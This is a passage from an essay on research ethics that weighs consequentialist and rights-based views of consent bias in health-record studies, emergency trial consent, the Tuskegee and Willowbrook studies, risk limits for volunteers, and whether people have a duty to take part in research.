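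*Health disparities and selection bias in obtaining broad consent* (Brütting, Moser and colleagues, 2025) found that 76.1 percent of the patients who consented at a German group practice had a chronic condition, compared with 51.6 percent of the practice's other patients. The consenting patients also saw a doctor more often, an average of 15 times a year compared with 9.2. Sick people may be more willing to help research, or the staff may have had more chances to ask them. The practice didn't record how many patients the staff asked, so it is impossible to tell these explanations apart.

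The bias can also affect what a researcher wants to study. According to *Consent to Medical Data Processing Among Adult Primary Care Patients* (2026), vaccinated patients were more likely to consent than unvaccinated ones, even after adjusting for social background and trust. If people who look after their health are more likely both to get vaccinated and to consent, a vaccine study limited to consenting patients could easily produce misleading results.

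### How large is the bias?

Researchers disagree about how serious a problem consent bias is. Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who favor using low-risk records without consent, describe one exchange about it. Rothstein and Shoben, who think the problem has been exaggerated, worked through numerical scenarios for a hypothetical study. They argued that the bias would probably be small, that statistical methods could reduce it further, and that the remainder would be tolerable. Groenwold and colleagues tried a wider range of numbers in the same hypothetical study and found that many produced extremely large biases. They also pointed out that nobody can know the true bias in a real study without data on the people who declined.

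Groenwold and colleagues are right that a few mild scenarios can't show that the bias is generally small, but their own scenarios show only what could happen. Cases where researchers happened to have everyone's data would be more useful.

In the late 1990s, Macleod and Watt reviewed the records of women with breast cancer, which did not then require consent. They later asked the women for consent to send them a questionnaire. *The impact of consent on observational research* (2008) reports what happened when they repeated their analysis using only the women who had agreed. The data no longer included any of the women whose cancer was locally advanced or had spread when they first saw a doctor. No statistical method could have corrected for their absence, because the sample contained no similar women who could be given extra weight.

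Zheng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias*, compared men who agreed to join a study with men who didn't at a veterans' hospital in Durham, North Carolina. An ethics committee let the researchers follow men who were due for a prostate biopsy through their records without asking for their consent. The hospital also invited the same men to join a separate study that required a blood sample and written consent. Of 2,202 men, 1,238 agreed. Biopsies found cancer in 58 percent of the men who agreed and 69 percent of those who didn't.

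Adjusting for age, test results and prostate size barely narrowed the gap in cancer between men who consented and men who didn't. Among non-Black men, the odds of cancer for those who consented were 0.50 times the odds for those who didn't before adjustment, and 0.53 times after. Among Black men, the ratio went from 0.72 to 0.78. (The paper's headline figure for all the men together is 0.41, which is odd because a combined figure would normally fall between those for the two groups.) Since the gap was wider among non-Black men, a study of only the men who consented would tend to exaggerate the link between race and cancer, although the gap could have been wider by chance.

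The Durham study probably overstates the problem for research on records alone, since some men who would share their records don't want to give blood or fill in questionnaires. Teams that find a large bias may also be more likely to publish it. Even so, these two studies make it hard to accept Rothstein and Shoben's reassurance as a general rule.

To measure consent bias properly, researchers need to see the records of people who didn't consent. Geneva's hospital doesn't allow this for patients who actively refused, so Bosmani and colleagues could not find out how those patients differed from everyone else. A strict consent rule would therefore make the bias it causes very hard to measure.

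### When nobody gets around to asking

Writers who warn about the drawbacks of requiring consent often mention the Hamburg cancer registry, whose first statistics date from the 1920s. Verity and Nicoll (2002), in *Consent, confidentiality, and the threat to public health surveillance*, report that notifications fell by 70 percent after the city began requiring patients' consent, and that this made the registry useless for comparisons with other places. Porsdam Mann and colleagues repeat the figure and add that research on the registry then stopped.

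The evidence for this is thin, because Verity and Nicoll relied on a personal communication from a cancer researcher and don't give the numbers behind the percentage. The damage also wasn't permanent. From 1995 to 2003, when doctors still needed consent to report a case, the registry recorded an estimated 95 percent of breast cancers, though only about three quarters of colon cancers. According to the Hamburg Cancer Registry's *Information for patients*, doctors now have to report every case and tell the patient, who can stop the report or let the registry keep the medical details without her name.

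Verity and Nicoll have better evidence from a British study of an eye disease in premature babies. Doctors had reported 235 cases without asking the parents. When researchers later wanted to ask for the parents' views, the doctors had to get consent first. They got it for 188 of 221 eligible cases, after an average of three months each. Only three parents refused. Nearly all the other cases were lost because doctors didn't complete the process, even though the researchers knew about the cases and kept reminding the doctors.

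Requiring patients to opt in also loses some who never get around to replying. *Ethical issues in implementation research* describes a randomized trial that invited people to a clinic for a study of angina. Of those who had to opt in, 38 percent came, compared with 50 percent of those who had to opt out. The patients who came from the opt-out group were also in poorer health than those from the opt-in group.

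Ethics committees can disagree about whether the same study needs consent. Kho and colleagues mention a study of children's emergency records that went to committees at 34 hospitals. Some committees required written consent, others required none, and four hospitals did not take part because of expected difficulties.

The drawbacks of requiring consent can vary widely with how hospitals carry it out, so a consequentialist would be mistaken to compare research without consent to consent at its worst. At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, 96 percent of the outpatients who responded agreed in advance to research on their records, according to a commentary by the pediatrician Donal Manning published with Verity and Nicoll's article. But a committee that assumes every hospital will do as well is probably wrong.

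### Consent in an emergency

In emergency research, the time spent asking for consent can harm the patient directly. The first CRASH trial tested steroids in 10,008 adults with head injuries, and getting consent delayed treatment by an average of 1.2 hours. CRASH-2 tested tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, in injured patients, and found that it helps less the later they receive it.

In a 2011 letter to *The Lancet*, *Effect of consent rituals on mortality in emergency care research*, Roberts, Prieto-Merino and colleagues combined these two findings. According to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Red tape for clinical trial consent can be lethal, experts say* (2011), they argued that "consent rituals" deprived about a sixth of the patients in CRASH-2 of the chance to benefit. They concluded that seeking consent is unethical if the delay could reduce or obscure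 a treatment's effect, even when the patient is conscious and relatives are available.

Suppose for simplicity that the drug works only within three hours of an injury. If treatment is delayed by 1.2 hours, a patient who reaches the hospital one hour after the injury can still benefit, but one who arrives after two hours can't. The number of patients who miss the benefit depends on how many arrive during the last 1.2 hours in which the drug works.

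The figure of one sixth is an estimate, because Roberts and colleagues took the delay from one trial and applied it to another. It measures lost chances rather than deaths, since some of these patients would have survived without the drug and others would have died even if they had received it immediately.

In one of several responses in *The Lancet*, Epstein and Wilson (2011) agreed that consent in an emergency is a ritual that fails to respect patients' autonomy, and that saving lives matters more. But they feared that drug companies would take advantage if emergency consent were abolished, and they wanted researchers to prove themselves trustworthy first. Roberts and colleagues replied that protecting patients from bad trials is the job of ethics committees, not of seriously ill people or their distressed relatives. This is a fair answer if the committees do that job well, which Epstein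 and Wilson doubted.

T. L. Zutlevics, who chaired an Australian hospital's ethics committee, objected that the argument relies on hindsight, because the doctors running the trial did not yet know that tranexamic acid works. If the drug had been useless or harmful, nobody would complain that patients had to wait for it. Roberts and colleagues answered that a delay can hide a harmful effect just as it can hide a beneficial one. Doctors had given steroids for head injuries for more than 30 years before the first CRASH trial showed that the treatment increased deaths.

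This reply works for future patients but not for those in the trial. Suppose doctors think a new drug is equally likely to prevent or cause ten deaths per thousand patients, and that waiting for consent halves the effect either way. Waiting then leads to five more deaths per thousand if the drug is good and five fewer if it is bad, so the expected number of deaths among people who get the drug stays the same. But a trial needs roughly four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large. If the trial is too small, it may miss the effect, and doctors could go on using a harmful drug or ignoring a good one. A consequentialist can count that as a serious harm of delay without relying on hindsight, but it falls mainly on people outside the trial.

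Zutlevics also thought that Roberts and colleagues gave too little weight to patients' right to have their autonomy respected. They replied that urgency rules out fully informed consent anyway, and that it makes no sense to demand more consent for a drug in a trial than for the same drug in ordinary care. A rights theorist could accept the first point for an unconscious patient and still think that a conscious one has a right to be told, in a sentence or two, that doctors are testing a drug on him, which would take much less than 1.2 hours. Against the second point, a patient in a trial is partly helping other people, and he may reasonably want a say in that.

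Strict rules can also shift the burden of research to other countries. Christiane Druml and Ernst Singer, of an ethics committee in Vienna, wrote that CRASH-2 couldn't enroll patients in Germany because insurers were unwilling to cover research on people who couldn't consent for themselves. German patients can now benefit from the trial's findings, although patients elsewhere took all the risks.

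### Does learning about the bias change people's minds?

If people object to research without consent only because they don't know about consent bias, explaining it should change their minds. Hill, Turner and colleagues (2013), in *Let's get the best quality research we can*, tested this in three discussion groups with 19 British men in their fifties and sixties. All of the men said they would let researchers see their records if asked, but they were evenly split over whether researchers could look without asking. After a presentation on how asking can bias a study, some of the reluctant men changed their minds.

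This is weak evidence. Hill and colleagues invited about 320 men and only 19 came, so those who came were probably unusually favourable to research. The people who explained the problem to them were also researchers who wanted to use medical records themselves. Two earlier studies gave people similar explanations, with less emphasis on bias, and found that individuals changed their minds in both directions while overall opinion hardly moved.

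A few of the men still wanted researchers to ask. One said he understood "the maths of it" but "would still like to be asked", and he could want this without misunderstanding the statistics. Manning's commentary makes the same point about Verity and Nicoll's argument, noting that people who base ethics on rights or duties will say that bypassing consent is harmful in itself, whatever the risks and benefits. If patients have a claim to be asked, respecting it means accepting a less accurate registry, just as giving everyone a fair trial means accepting that some guilty people go free. Evidence about the loss of accuracy matters a great deal to a consequentialist, and also to a rights theorist who thinks the claim can be overridden when enough is at stake, but it can't show that patients have no such claim.

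The evidence suggests that excluding only patients who refuse loses far fewer of them than excluding everyone who doesn't sign. In Geneva, a hospital would have lost about 6 percent of the patients it wrote to under the first rule, but lost 77 percent under the second. A consequentialist has good reason to prefer an opt-out rule, provided that those who refuse don't differ so much from other patients that leaving them out distorts the results. A rights theorist has to decide whether silence can count as permission. It might, if the patient has read the letter and knows how to refuse. But the Geneva hospital first sent its letters in French, and a patient who can't read French hasn't agreed to anything by not replying.

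## May a few people be harmed in research to help many?

A hospital that reads a patient's records because she never answered its letter does her very little harm, even if it wrongs her. But experiments can damage people's health or kill them. Critics of consequentialism say that anyone who judges actions by their total benefits and harms must approve of harming people in this way whenever it helps enough others.

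Their standard example is a surgeon with five patients who will die without transplants, a case that Philippa Foot sketched in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later filled in. A healthy man whose organs could save all five comes in for a checkup. If the surgeon kills him and transplants his organs, one person dies instead of five, yet nearly everybody thinks this would be wrong. Foot also asked why we don't feel justified in killing people for the sake of cancer research.

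Suppose researchers could secretly infect ten prisoners with a fatal disease, and doing so would give them a one in ten chance of finding a cure that saves 1,000 people. The expected gain is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 lives, against ten lives lost. If no other plan would do better, an act consequentialist has to say that the researchers ought to infect the prisoners.

Most consequentialists reply that there is nearly always a better plan. Researchers can look for volunteers or study people who have already caught the disease, and a surgeon who killed patients for their organs would soon scare the others away. But a critic can stipulate that no volunteers are available and that nobody will find out. A rule consequentialist can still refuse, because a rule that permitted such experiments would do more harm than good. An act consequentialist has to accept that harming the few would be right in that case,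 but might add, with Hare, that our horror at the idea is useful in real life even if it is a poor guide to imaginary cases.

### Tuskegee and Willowbrook

Between 1932 and 1972, the US Public Health Service followed about 600 poor Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, to study the effects of untreated syphilis. Roughly two thirds of the men had the disease. *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (Alsan and Wanamaker, 2016) describes how the staff told the men they had "bad blood", offered them hot meals and burial payments, and let them believe they were getting treatment. A letter inviting them to a painful spinal tap presented it as their last chance for a second examination. Penicillin became the standard treatment by the mid-1940s, but the staff withheld it and discouraged the men from seeing other doctors. Dozens of their wives and children caught syphilis.

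The Tuskegee syphilis study was not a secret. Its researchers published updates in a medical journal, according to *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events*. White (2020), in *More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis*, corrects some popular accounts by noting that Black-run institutions, including the Tuskegee Institute, helped with the study and that some of the men received penicillin.

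The outcomes don't come close to justifying the Tuskegee syphilis study. By 1932, doctors already knew most of what untreated syphilis does, as Alsan and Wanamaker point out, citing the historian James Jones. A defender could say that treatment was then long, toxic and too expensive for the men, so observing them did them little harm. That defense failed once penicillin became available. Penicillin also made the knowledge much less useful, since doctors could now cure the disease the staff were still tracking. White's correction makes the science look worse, because a study of untreated syphilis is much less useful if some of the subjects get treatment.

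The hepatitis studies at Willowbrook are a harder case. From 1956 until about 1970, a team led by the pediatrician Saul Krugman deliberately infected children with hepatitis at the Willowbrook State School, an overcrowded institution on Staten Island for children with intellectual disabilities. Their parents had signed consent forms, although for a time the research unit was the only part of the school with room for new children. Krugman defended the work largely by its outcomes. He argued that most new children would catch hepatitis anyway, usually in a mild form, and that those in his unit got better care than the rest. His team also showed that there were two kinds of hepatitis, and that infected blood serum, once boiled, gave some protection against one of them, which was a step toward a vaccine.

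Suppose that 80 of every 100 new children would have caught hepatitis anyway. Infecting all 100 adds only 20 cases. But the 80 cases resulted from how the state ran the school. If clean wards and injections of antibodies could have reduced them to 20, infecting the children added 80 cases compared with the best alternative. Krugman could answer that he didn't run the school, but he could have given every child antibodies, which his team knew gave some protection, and he could have looked for adult volunteers.

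So the outcomes probably don't justify Willowbrook either. But hepatitis B vaccines have saved a great many lives, and the benefits of a study like Krugman's could conceivably outweigh its harms.

### Using people as means

Rights theorists want an objection that holds even when the research would do more good than harm. Kant held that we must never treat humanity, in ourselves or anyone else, merely as a means, but always also as an end. The word "merely" matters because using someone as a means can be acceptable, as when a patient uses her doctor to get well. Kant's example of what he forbids is a man who borrows money with a false promise to repay it. The lender can't agree to this, because he wouldn't lend if he knew the promise was false. The Tuskegee letter is the same kind of deception. Men who came for a special examination could not agree to give spinal fluid for research, because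 the staff hid that purpose from them.

Palmieri's *Treating the Body as a Thing* describes a view that the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave in a 1968 lecture. Jonas thought that experimenting on a person does something worse than use him as a means, because it turns him into "a passive thing merely to be acted on", a sample that stands for other people. A conscripted soldier, for instance, also serves others' purposes, but he still acts. For Jonas, consent alone doesn't put this right, because someone can permit an experiment without caring about its purpose. The subject must make the cause his own, so that he wills his part in it.

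Jonas therefore argued that researchers should recruit themselves first, then the best educated, most motivated and least dependent people they can find, and the sick last. Sick people should be studied only in connection with their own disease. Jonas knew that this would slow medicine down but thought the delay justified, because "progress is an optional goal, not an unconditional commitment".

The cancer researcher Janet Rowley objected at the President's Council on Bioethics' *Sixth Meeting* (2002) that many patients who have run out of treatments are desperate to join experiments. Gilbert Meilaender, a theologian, replied that nobody is handier than a desperate man. Another member mentioned early cancer trials in which only about 4 to 6 percent of subjects could expect any direct benefit, usually just a smaller tumor, while many clung to the belief that the trial would help them. Such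 a patient hasn't made the research his own cause, even if he signs the form eagerly. Someone who checks consent only for force and fraud would miss this problem.

Ducar (2014), in *The Sin and Guilt of Inaction*, argues that the policy relies on educated enthusiasts, who are not typical patients, so a drug that works for them may not work for others. Ducar also thinks progress seems optional only to people in rich countries. The US withdrew an early vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhea, because it sometimes led to a dangerous bowel obstruction. In some poor countries, rotavirus was killing as many as one child in 200, and the same vaccine might have been well worth testing there. Jonas did allow that we wrong our descendants if we leave a disease uncured through sheer neglect, which partly answers Ducar's point.

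Robert Nozick defended the rights view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Under a "utilitarianism of rights", a researcher may abuse one subject to stop colleagues from abusing five. Nozick forbids this because he treats rights as side constraints, which limit what each person may do in pursuit of any goal. The researcher should choose the best available act in which she violates nobody's rights.

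Nozick's reason is that people are separate. It makes sense for me to go through a painful hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because I get both the pain and the benefit. Nozick thinks utilitarians wrongly treat society as one big person who could make the same trade. In his view, there are only individuals, and using one of them to benefit others does nothing for that person. But each of the five abused subjects is also a separate person with only one life, so it isn't obvious why separateness favors the one. Frances Kamm answers that if it were permissible to kill one person to prevent five killings, everyone would have a lower moral status, because others would sometimes be allowed to sacrifice them. A consequentialist will question whether this higher status benefits the five who die.

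### When rights give way

Nozick left open whether side constraints may be violated to prevent a catastrophe, as rights may be in many other theories. Michael Moore defends a threshold view, on which it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save two others, or ten, but permissible to do so to save a large enough number.

Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives. Researchers may then infect an unwilling prisoner to save 1,000 people but not to save 999. Larry Alexander and other critics find any such line arbitrary. A defender can reply that the line is blurred, like the one between a hill and a mountain, but that doesn't settle which lives to count together. Suppose two diseases will each kill 600 people, and researchers could cure either one by killing one prisoner. Neither experiment reaches the threshold alone, but together they would save 1,200 people, so the researchers could make both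 permissible by putting them in one application.

The defender can prevent this by requiring 1,000 lives saved *for each person killed*. But then the right starts to look like an exchange rate, and a consequentialist who thought killings were exceptionally bad could use the same one. The defender and the consequentialist would still disagree about whether to kill one person to stop others from killing two.

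Experiments also rarely guarantee success. If the threshold applies to lives that researchers are certain to save, hardly any experiment could reach it. If it applies to expected lives saved, a one in a million chance of saving a billion people counts as 1,000 lives, and researchers could justify almost anything by naming a sufficiently frightening disease. To avoid both results, a threshold theorist must also say how likely success has to be. Jonas took a stricter view of what counts as an emergency. As Leon Kass summarized him for the President's Council on Bioethics, averting a disaster is different from promoting a good, and medical research is usually more like promoting a good.

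### What the exposure of Tuskegee cost

Consequentialists often answer the charge by pointing to what happens when people find out. The Associated Press broke the Tuskegee story in 1972, and the economists Alsan and Wanamaker tried to measure its effect on older Black men's health. They couldn't reliably isolate that effect by comparing only the years before and after 1972, because so much else was changing, including access to public health insurance. They therefore combined that comparison with two others, between Black men and other groups and between people living near Tuskegee and those farther away.

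In an invented example, Black men near Tuskegee make one fewer doctor visit a year after 1972, while white men there make half a visit more, so Black men lose 1.5 visits relative to white men. Far away, Black men's visits don't change and white men's again rise by half a visit, so Black men lose 0.5 relative to white men. The difference, one visit a year, is the estimated effect of being near Tuskegee. Anything that affected all Black men equally, or everyone in one region equally, cancels out.

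Alsan and Wanamaker looked at people aged 45 to 74, who have the most to gain from routine care. For each standard deviation closer to Tuskegee, Black men had 1.29 fewer outpatient contacts with doctors per year relative to white men, and 0.97 fewer relative to Black women. Their death rate rose by about 3.6 percent relative to white men and 7.1 percent relative to Black women. From this, Alsan and Wanamaker estimated that news of the Tuskegee study reduced Black men's life expectancy at 45 by up to 1.4 years, or about 35 percent of the 3.94-year gap between Black and white men in 1980.

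They also checked whether the pattern was specific to Tuskegee by repeating the analysis as if the study had taken place elsewhere. The real location gave a stronger result than 92 to 98 percent of the others. This is good but not overwhelming evidence, since up to 8 percent of places with no such study showed a result at least as strong.

In The Incidental Economist's *Trust in doctors, care seeking, and men’s health*, Bill Gardner warns that something else may have happened in the Southeast around 1972. He is also surprised that the effect appears only in men, since Black women know about Tuskegee too. Alsan and Wanamaker attribute this to women identifying less with the subjects and having usually dealt with doctors during childbirth. The evidence for a link to trust is weaker still, because the survey they used asked about trust in doctors only in 1998. Black men who lived nearer to Tuskegee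 trusted doctors less that year, but nobody knows whether they had trusted doctors more in 1971.

Robert Kaestner, the harshest critic, reexamines the data in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment* (Econ Journal Watch, 2024) and concludes that they provide no credible evidence that the experiment raised Black men's mortality. He accepts that it could plausibly have created mistrust. *Study underlines role of past injustices in medical mistrust* (Baggett, 2024) reports newer University of Georgia research in which Black people who lived closer to Tuskegee were much slower than their white neighbors to get COVID-19 vaccines. This finding fits Alsan and Wanamaker's account, but it also relies on distance from Tuskegee, and it concerns vaccination rather than deaths. There is little basis for confidence in the exact figure of 1.4 years.

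Even if the true loss was only a tenth of the estimate, or 51 days per man, it would come to about 140,000 years of life for every million men. If each of the roughly 400 subjects with syphilis lost ten years, they lost 4,000 years in total. By this count, a journalist's truthful report on the study led to most of the harm, which fell on men the researchers never met.

This is awkward for a consequentialist because it suggests that an official who learned of the study in 1972 had a strong reason to stop it, treat the survivors and keep the study secret. The consequentialist can reply that the publicity also did good, since it led to hearings and to the National Research Act of 1974, which may have prevented other abuses. But whether the researchers wronged the men surely doesn't depend on whether the publicity did more good than harm.

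A consequentialist can condemn the Tuskegee study without counting the harm caused by its exposure, because the study did great harm for very little knowledge even while few people had heard of it. But to condemn the experiment on the ten prisoners, she has to count the risk of exposure, because the experiment does more good than harm if nobody finds out. Her critics care most about this case, and her only reply, that secrets are hard to keep, isn't enough.

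### Volunteers who accept great risks

Eyal counters that Kantian ethics has trouble with research ethics too. Suppose a healthy woman volunteers for a drug study because the results may help many others, though the drug has a one in five chance of killing her. She understands the science thoroughly, and nobody has pressured her. Most ethics committees would turn her down, but Kantians who think it wrong to force choices on adults for their own good can't easily explain why.

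Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, point out that research regulations around the world set no upper limit on the risks that consenting adults may take, even though most committees think some risks are too high. People usually defend a limit by saying that a death could damage public trust. Segal and Wendler object that this makes the case for a limit depend on whether the public finds out. The consequentialist's position on the prisoners had the same weakness. Here, a consequentialist can at least add that the woman's death would be bad in itself, and turn her down if the risk to her outweighs the likely benefits, but must let her take part if the benefits are greater.

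Kant could have objected to the woman's choice, because he believed in duties to oneself. He condemned selling a tooth for transplant, and he wondered whether smallpox inoculation was permissible, since it endangered a healthy person's life to protect it. Few modern Kantians would go that far. A more promising answer is that the researcher has to justify giving someone a drug that may well kill her, and he doesn't force anything on her by refusing. This explains why he may refuse, but not why a committee may stop him if he is willing to give her the drug.

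David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, proposed a fixed limit in 2012: no healthy volunteer should face more than a 1 percent chance of serious harm, such as death, permanent disability or severe illness. He draws on both sides of the debate. Injuries can harm research institutions and science as well as the volunteers. Volunteers also usually don't fully understand the risks, so a limit is a form of *soft* paternalism, which protects people from choices they haven't really made. A Kantian can accept that because it doesn't override anyone's informed will. But this second reason doesn't explain why the woman with the drug should be turned away, because she fully understands the risk.

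According to *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies*, research ethicists have reached no consensus on an upper limit on risk to healthy volunteers. Some want no limit, provided that the volunteers are competent and the study is important enough. Others have suggested a 1 percent risk of death, or whatever risk society accepts for living organ donors. Donating a kidney carries a risk of death of roughly 3 in 10,000, which is far below 1 percent.

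Eyal complains that many deontologists can't easily explain why anyone should make others obtain consent. The same complaint applies to abuse in general. If Peter runs an abusive study on Paul, most people think that Mary, a stranger to both, may step in and sometimes must. Kantians can appeal to Kant's political philosophy, which allows a state to use force against someone who interferes with another person's freedom. That would cover Mary if she is a judge or sits on an ethics committee. If she is a campaigner in another country, she might still have a duty to help Paul, as she would if he were drowning. But Kant thought that people have wide latitude in choosing whom to help and how much, and it's hard to believe that officials who knew about the Tuskegee study had much latitude about whether to stop it.

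This shows that a rights theorist needs a theory of enforcement as well as a list of things researchers may not do. I don't think it refutes Kantian ethics, since a theory like Nozick's can give Paul an enforceable right from the start.

### Is research utilitarian by nature?

London (2022), in *For the Common Good*, calls the idea that research is inherently utilitarian a dogma. Much of the debate rests on the assumption that researchers, without outside constraints, would have every reason to sacrifice their subjects. The argument is that a doctor's job is to do the best for her patient, while a researcher's job is to produce knowledge that helps many more future patients. US regulations seem to confirm this because they allow risks that are reasonable in relation to the importance of the knowledge.

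London accepts that a study is unethical if it can't produce anything valuable, but nothing follows from that about how much researchers may demand of the people in it. The argument for sacrificing subjects to gain valuable knowledge depends on there being no other way to gain it, and usually there is. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, experts favored more than a dozen different treatments on little evidence. A patient could reasonably choose a doctor who favored any one of them. London concludes that she could just as reasonably join a trial that assigned her one of them at random, and that researchers would learn which treatments worked without asking her to give anything up.

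Some studies ask people to accept a burden, such as a biopsy that won't help them. London thinks even this need not go against their interests, because people care about more than their health. Suppose taking part has an effect of −2 on a person's health, and what the study will discover is worth 5 to her. She gains 3 if she and enough others join, loses 2 if she joins but the study fails for lack of volunteers, and gets 0 if she stays out. She therefore has good reason to join if she expects enough others to, and the study can go ahead without her interests being sacrificed.

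However, this assumes that she gets nothing from the study if she stays out. A trial with thousands of volunteers will almost certainly succeed without her, so if she cares only about the knowledge, she can stay at home and get 5. London's argument works better for someone who wants to *contribute*, as a firefighter wants to put out fires and not merely to hear that they are out. Many people do want to contribute, though perhaps not enough for every study.

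If London is right, the surgeon case is a poor model for most research, because researchers can usually get what they need from people who have good reasons to help. His argument doesn't settle what an act consequentialist should say about the ten prisoners, who don't want to help and have no choice.

### A hundred volunteers or thirty thousand

Even when volunteers are willing, there is still a question about how to count the risk. In a field trial of a vaccine, researchers vaccinate thousands of people and wait to see who falls ill. In an infection trial, also called a challenge trial, they deliberately infect a small number of volunteers. The article *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* reports no deaths and very few lasting injuries in recent trials of this kind, although many volunteers have severe symptoms for a short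 time and researchers may not have published every complication.

Suppose each volunteer in an infection trial has a 2 in 10,000 chance of serious harm from the study, and each person in a field trial has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If *n* people each face an independent risk *p*, the chance that at least one is harmed is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| | Infection trial | Field trial |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 30,000 |
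| Risk to each person | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that anyone is badly hurt | about 2% | about 95% |
| Expected number badly hurt | 0.02 | 3 |

A volunteer who cares only about her own safety should prefer the field trial, and so should a rights theorist who compares people's complaints one at a time, because the strongest complaint anyone in that trial can make in advance is about a risk of 2 in 10,000. Eyal thinks it matters more whether anybody gets hurt, and that many scientists who called COVID-19 infection trials too risky overlooked how few people would be in them.

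He is right that the number of people matters, but for a utilitarian the expected number of injuries is a better measure of harm than the chance that anyone is hurt. If the field trial grew to 300,000 people, the expected number of injuries would rise from 3 to 30, while the chance of at least one would rise only from 95 percent to nearly 100. That chance is more useful for predicting a scandal, since a single death may put a trial on the front page.

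Resnik's limit has the opposite problem, because it applies to each volunteer separately. A trial that exposed 100 people to a 1 percent risk of serious injury each would stay within the limit. The researchers should still expect one serious injury on average, with a 63 percent chance of at least one. With 10,000 volunteers at the same risk, they should expect 100. A committee that cares about total harm needs a second limit, or must at least ask whether a smaller trial would answer the question.

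A rights theorist can accept that fewer total injuries are better when everyone has agreed to take part. But she will also object that researchers in an infection trial give people the disease on purpose, whereas those in a field trial only wait to see who catches it. Informed volunteers can waive that objection, so it is weaker here than at Willowbrook.

The expected number of injuries among the subjects is much lower in the infection trial, 0.02 against 3, but a consequentialist must also count injuries to the public. Suppose the 1 in 10,000 risk comes from a side effect of the vaccine. If all 30,000 people in the field trial get the vaccine, there is a 95 percent chance that the side effect hurts someone and is detected before the public gets it. In a trial of 100 people, the chance of detecting it is about 1 percent. If ten million people then took the vaccine, about 1,000 of them would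 be badly hurt. The infection trial could still save many more lives than that if it brought a good vaccine out months earlier in a deadly epidemic. Researchers could also use it to weed out vaccines that don't work, and then give only the most promising one to thousands of people to check that it is safe.

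## When may health records be studied without consent?

Reading a patient's records can't physically injure her, so people who would never allow a vaccine to be tested on her without her consent may be fairly relaxed about researchers using her records without it. Some ethicists go further and argue that patients owe researchers the use of their records. If they are right, a patient who refuses is doing something wrong, and her consent may be no more necessary than a taxpayer's consent to being taxed.

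### Is taking part in research a duty?

In 2005, the British bioethicist John Harris argued that people have a moral duty to support medical research and, where necessary, to take part in it. According to BioEdge, he compared this duty to paying taxes, serving on juries and wearing seat belts, and proposed adding a sentence to the Declaration of Helsinki calling sufficiently important research on people "both permissible and mandatory".

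In *Free Riders and Pious Sons*, Chan and Harris (2008) defend Harris's two arguments for a duty to research. The first is about fairness. Almost everybody benefits from past research, and someone who enjoys the benefits while leaving the work to others is a free rider. In *John Harris' argument for a duty to research*, Iain Brassington objects that people do contribute, through taxes and insurance. Chan and Harris reply that paying 50p toward a £10 ride is still unfair, and that research needs people as well as money. If everyone on a beach has helped to pay for a lifeguard, and the lifeguard wanders off while a swimmer is drowning, having paid doesn't excuse the others from helping.

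The second argument is about rescue. People ought to prevent serious harm when they reasonably can, and research prevents serious harm. Most consequentialists will prefer this argument, because unless they count fairness as a good in itself, they see nothing wrong with an unfair act that makes nothing worse. Chan and Harris call the justification for this duty "not deontological but consequentialist". What matters is that somebody pulls the swimmer out, and once somebody has, nobody else needs to jump in. (They aren't utilitarians, though, since they deny that well-being is something to maximize.)

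*Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty* replies that neither argument establishes a specific duty to take part in research. A perfect duty, such as the duty to repay a loan, specifies what a person owes and to whom. An imperfect duty leaves the person free to choose when, where and how to help. Someone who gives blood and spends her Saturdays at a food bank may have done her share without joining a study. Chan and Harris answer that helping in one way doesn't excuse a person from helping in another. A man on his way to a research appointment should stop to save a drowning child, but he should still turn up the next day.

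The reply from imperfect duty, that people may choose how they help others, works well for drug trials, because a volunteer can't spend the same Saturday at the clinic and the food bank. It is much weaker for records, because letting a researcher read a patient's file takes none of the patient's time and leaves them just as free to give blood. A critic can still insist that the freedom to choose how to help includes the freedom to refuse this kind of help, even for a poor reason.

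### The argument from easy rescue

Porsdam Mann and colleagues use the idea of rescue to argue that most studies of health records shouldn't need consent. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. If a person can greatly benefit someone else at little cost to herself, she ought to do so. This is the duty of easy rescue.
2. If many people can together produce a large benefit at little cost to each, each of them ought to play her part.
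3. Research on health records can produce large benefits, and its main cost to patients is the added risk of a privacy breach.
4. In most of these studies, that risk is minimal.
5. So patients ought to contribute their records to such studies, and researchers shouldn't have to ask for consent.

The first step of the argument comes from Peter Singer's 1972 example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passerby ought to wade in, even though he will get his clothes muddy. One patient's record rarely saves anyone, so the second step extends the duty to cases where many people must contribute. Porsdam Mann and colleagues think that if the blood shortage would end if everybody mailed in a few milliliters of blood, everybody ought to do it. A study of the side effects of statins, which lower cholesterol, similarly needs data from a great many people. The study might find nothing, but someone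 who signs an organ donor card can't be sure of helping anyone either. Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept that the less likely the benefit is, the less people are obliged to do.

They defend the fourth step by comparing the risk of research with other risks. About 0.7 percent of Americans are injured on the road each year, and 0.01 percent die. They estimate that care providers have a breach rate of 0.02 percent a year, far below the road injury rate, so the risk would be smaller even if every breach were as bad as a road injury. They also point out that doctors use the same records every day, often with weaker security, and that people accept small risks for the public good when they get vaccinated.

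The comparison with doctors is weaker than it seems. If research were as risky for a patient's privacy as ordinary care, it would double her total risk without giving her any treatment in return. Small risks also add up. If each of 100 studies in a year added a 0.02 percent chance of a breach, her chance of at least one would be about 2 percent, nearly three times the chance of a road injury. The true added risk of each study is probably much lower than that.

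A utilitarian should also be wary of the second step, because it ignores the total loss. Suppose a study would give one patient ten more years of life but impose a loss equivalent to six minutes of life on each of a million other people. Those losses add up to about 11.4 years, so the study would do more harm than good. The second step still implies that everyone ought to contribute, because the benefit is large and each person's loss is tiny.

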